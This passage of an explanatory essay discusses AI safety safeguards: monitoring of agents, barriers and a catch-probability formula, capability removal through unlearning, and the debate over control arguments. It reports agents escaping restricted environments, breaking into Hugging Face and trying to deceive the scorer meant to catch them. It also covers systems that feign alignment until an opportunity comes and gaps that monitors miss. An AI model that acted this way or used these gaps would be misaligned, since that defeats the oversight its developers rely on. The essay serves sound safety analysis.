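A more skilled agent doesn't necessarily have worse aims, but proving that its aims are good is difficult. Clymer and colleagues say that arguing convincingly that an advanced system is trustworthy will probably require fundamental research advances. Tests may miss harmful behaviour that is very rare, and a system that is only pretending to be aligned may behave well until it sees a promising opportunity to misbehave.

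OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its system used about 20% as much as the model activity it monitored. The system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and sends possible problems to larger automated investigators.

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose, but its effect on agents is uncertain. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive the scorer they expected to catch them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

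### How removal helps the other safeguards

A barrier can force an agent to make several attempts before it succeeds, and each attempt gives a monitor something to notice. Suppose an attempt gets through with probability *p*, and a monitor catches each failed attempt with probability *d*, after which staff stop the agent for good. The chance that the agent ever gets through, however long it keeps trying, is

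*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If *p* is 0.0125% and the monitor catches only one failed attempt in ten, the agent's chance of succeeding before it is caught is about 0.12%, compared with 71% over 10,000 unmonitored attempts. The common cause raises the monitored figure to about 9%. A mediocre monitor can therefore greatly improve on a strong barrier alone, but it helps much less when the barrier often fails on the first attempt. The formula also assumes that staff act on every alert and that no other agent continues the work.

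Barriers also give monitoring more time to catch an agent before it does serious harm. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes a replay of the July incident, in which OpenAI's newer monitoring system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, long before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built this system after the incident, so it may do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. A September incident is better evidence because it happened during actual operation. A model found a way onto the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

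Blocked attempts can also help developers check alignment. An agent that tries to get around a clear prohibition reveals a problem with its training before it gains access. The absence of such attempts is weaker evidence of alignment, since an agent that expects to fail might not try. Removal similarly supports deterrence, because a customer who tries to restore missing knowledge through a fine-tuning service leaves training examples that staff can trace to an account.

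These benefits depend on unusual behaviour standing out. If missing permissions block 21% of honest tasks, as they did in Noyan's system, a monitor that treated each blocked task as suspicious would overwhelm its staff with about 210 false alarms per 1,000 honest tasks. Looking up a missing fact with a permitted search tool may trigger no warning, and a developer can't see what happens to a model on someone else's computer.

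### What removal costs legitimate users

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that unlearning is better suited to deleting specific data than to controlling capabilities. A developer can identify a person's private details and try to remove them, but a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge spread through the model, most of which may be harmless. For example, a model that has unlearned a way of breaking into software might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. Removing those concepts too would make the model useless to ordinary programmers.

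Some people need knowledge that others could use to do harm. Security staff, for example, need detailed information about software flaws to repair them. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest that access should depend on context. A company could withhold the knowledge from its general model and provide it separately to verified professionals, but students and others without recognised credentials would still not have access to it.

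Removal can also weaken other safeguards. A model that no longer understands a type of software flaw may write code that contains it, and would make a poor monitor for agents that exploit such flaws. Barez and colleagues add that repeated unlearning can cause cumulative damage, because each round starts with an already impaired model. Combining several safety techniques can have a similar effect.

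Barez and colleagues' paper mainly reviews other research, and some of its claims have stronger support than others. The drawbacks for users are well documented. For example, Rathi and Radford's filtered model described bone cysts as bacteria, which would not help a patient. There is less evidence that models rebuild dangerous capabilities from harmless knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small filtered models apparently inferred little of the missing biology. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one component of a safety framework.

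### The dispute over relying on removal

Supporters of removal argue that no other safeguard remains reliable when a system or its user has bad intentions. Alignment may have failed without anyone noticing, a monitor may be fooled, and a penalty may not deter the actor. But a missing credential limits a hostile agent as much as a friendly one. OpenAI partly accepts this argument for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm at that stage, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and trains frontier models without live internet access.

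The argument is especially strong for models with public weights, because alignment and monitoring are easy to remove after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call training data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. But they also say society can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public, and they recommend preparing for misuse. Models can easily be taught the missing knowledge again, which supports their caution.

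Critics reply that removal works best on weak systems, which pose the least danger. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that inability and control arguments both require a system's capabilities to stay below some threshold, so both will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Control arguments assume that testers can find attacks at least as good as the system's own, and this assumption becomes hard to justify once the system matches human experts. According to Axios, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same.

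Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong at their best but weak at covering more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. They expect control arguments to last longer, because testers know the defences, can try many attacks and can use AI to help, as OpenAI already does. That advantage may disappear when a system can devise plans that the testers would not think of, even with AI's help.

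The critics are probably right about where the trend leads, but the trustworthiness arguments they prefer aren't ready. If those arguments still need fundamental research, removal could fail before developers can show that a system is safe without it. One response is to slow the growth of capabilities until safeguards catch up. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour.

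The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become better at getting around its restrictions without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.
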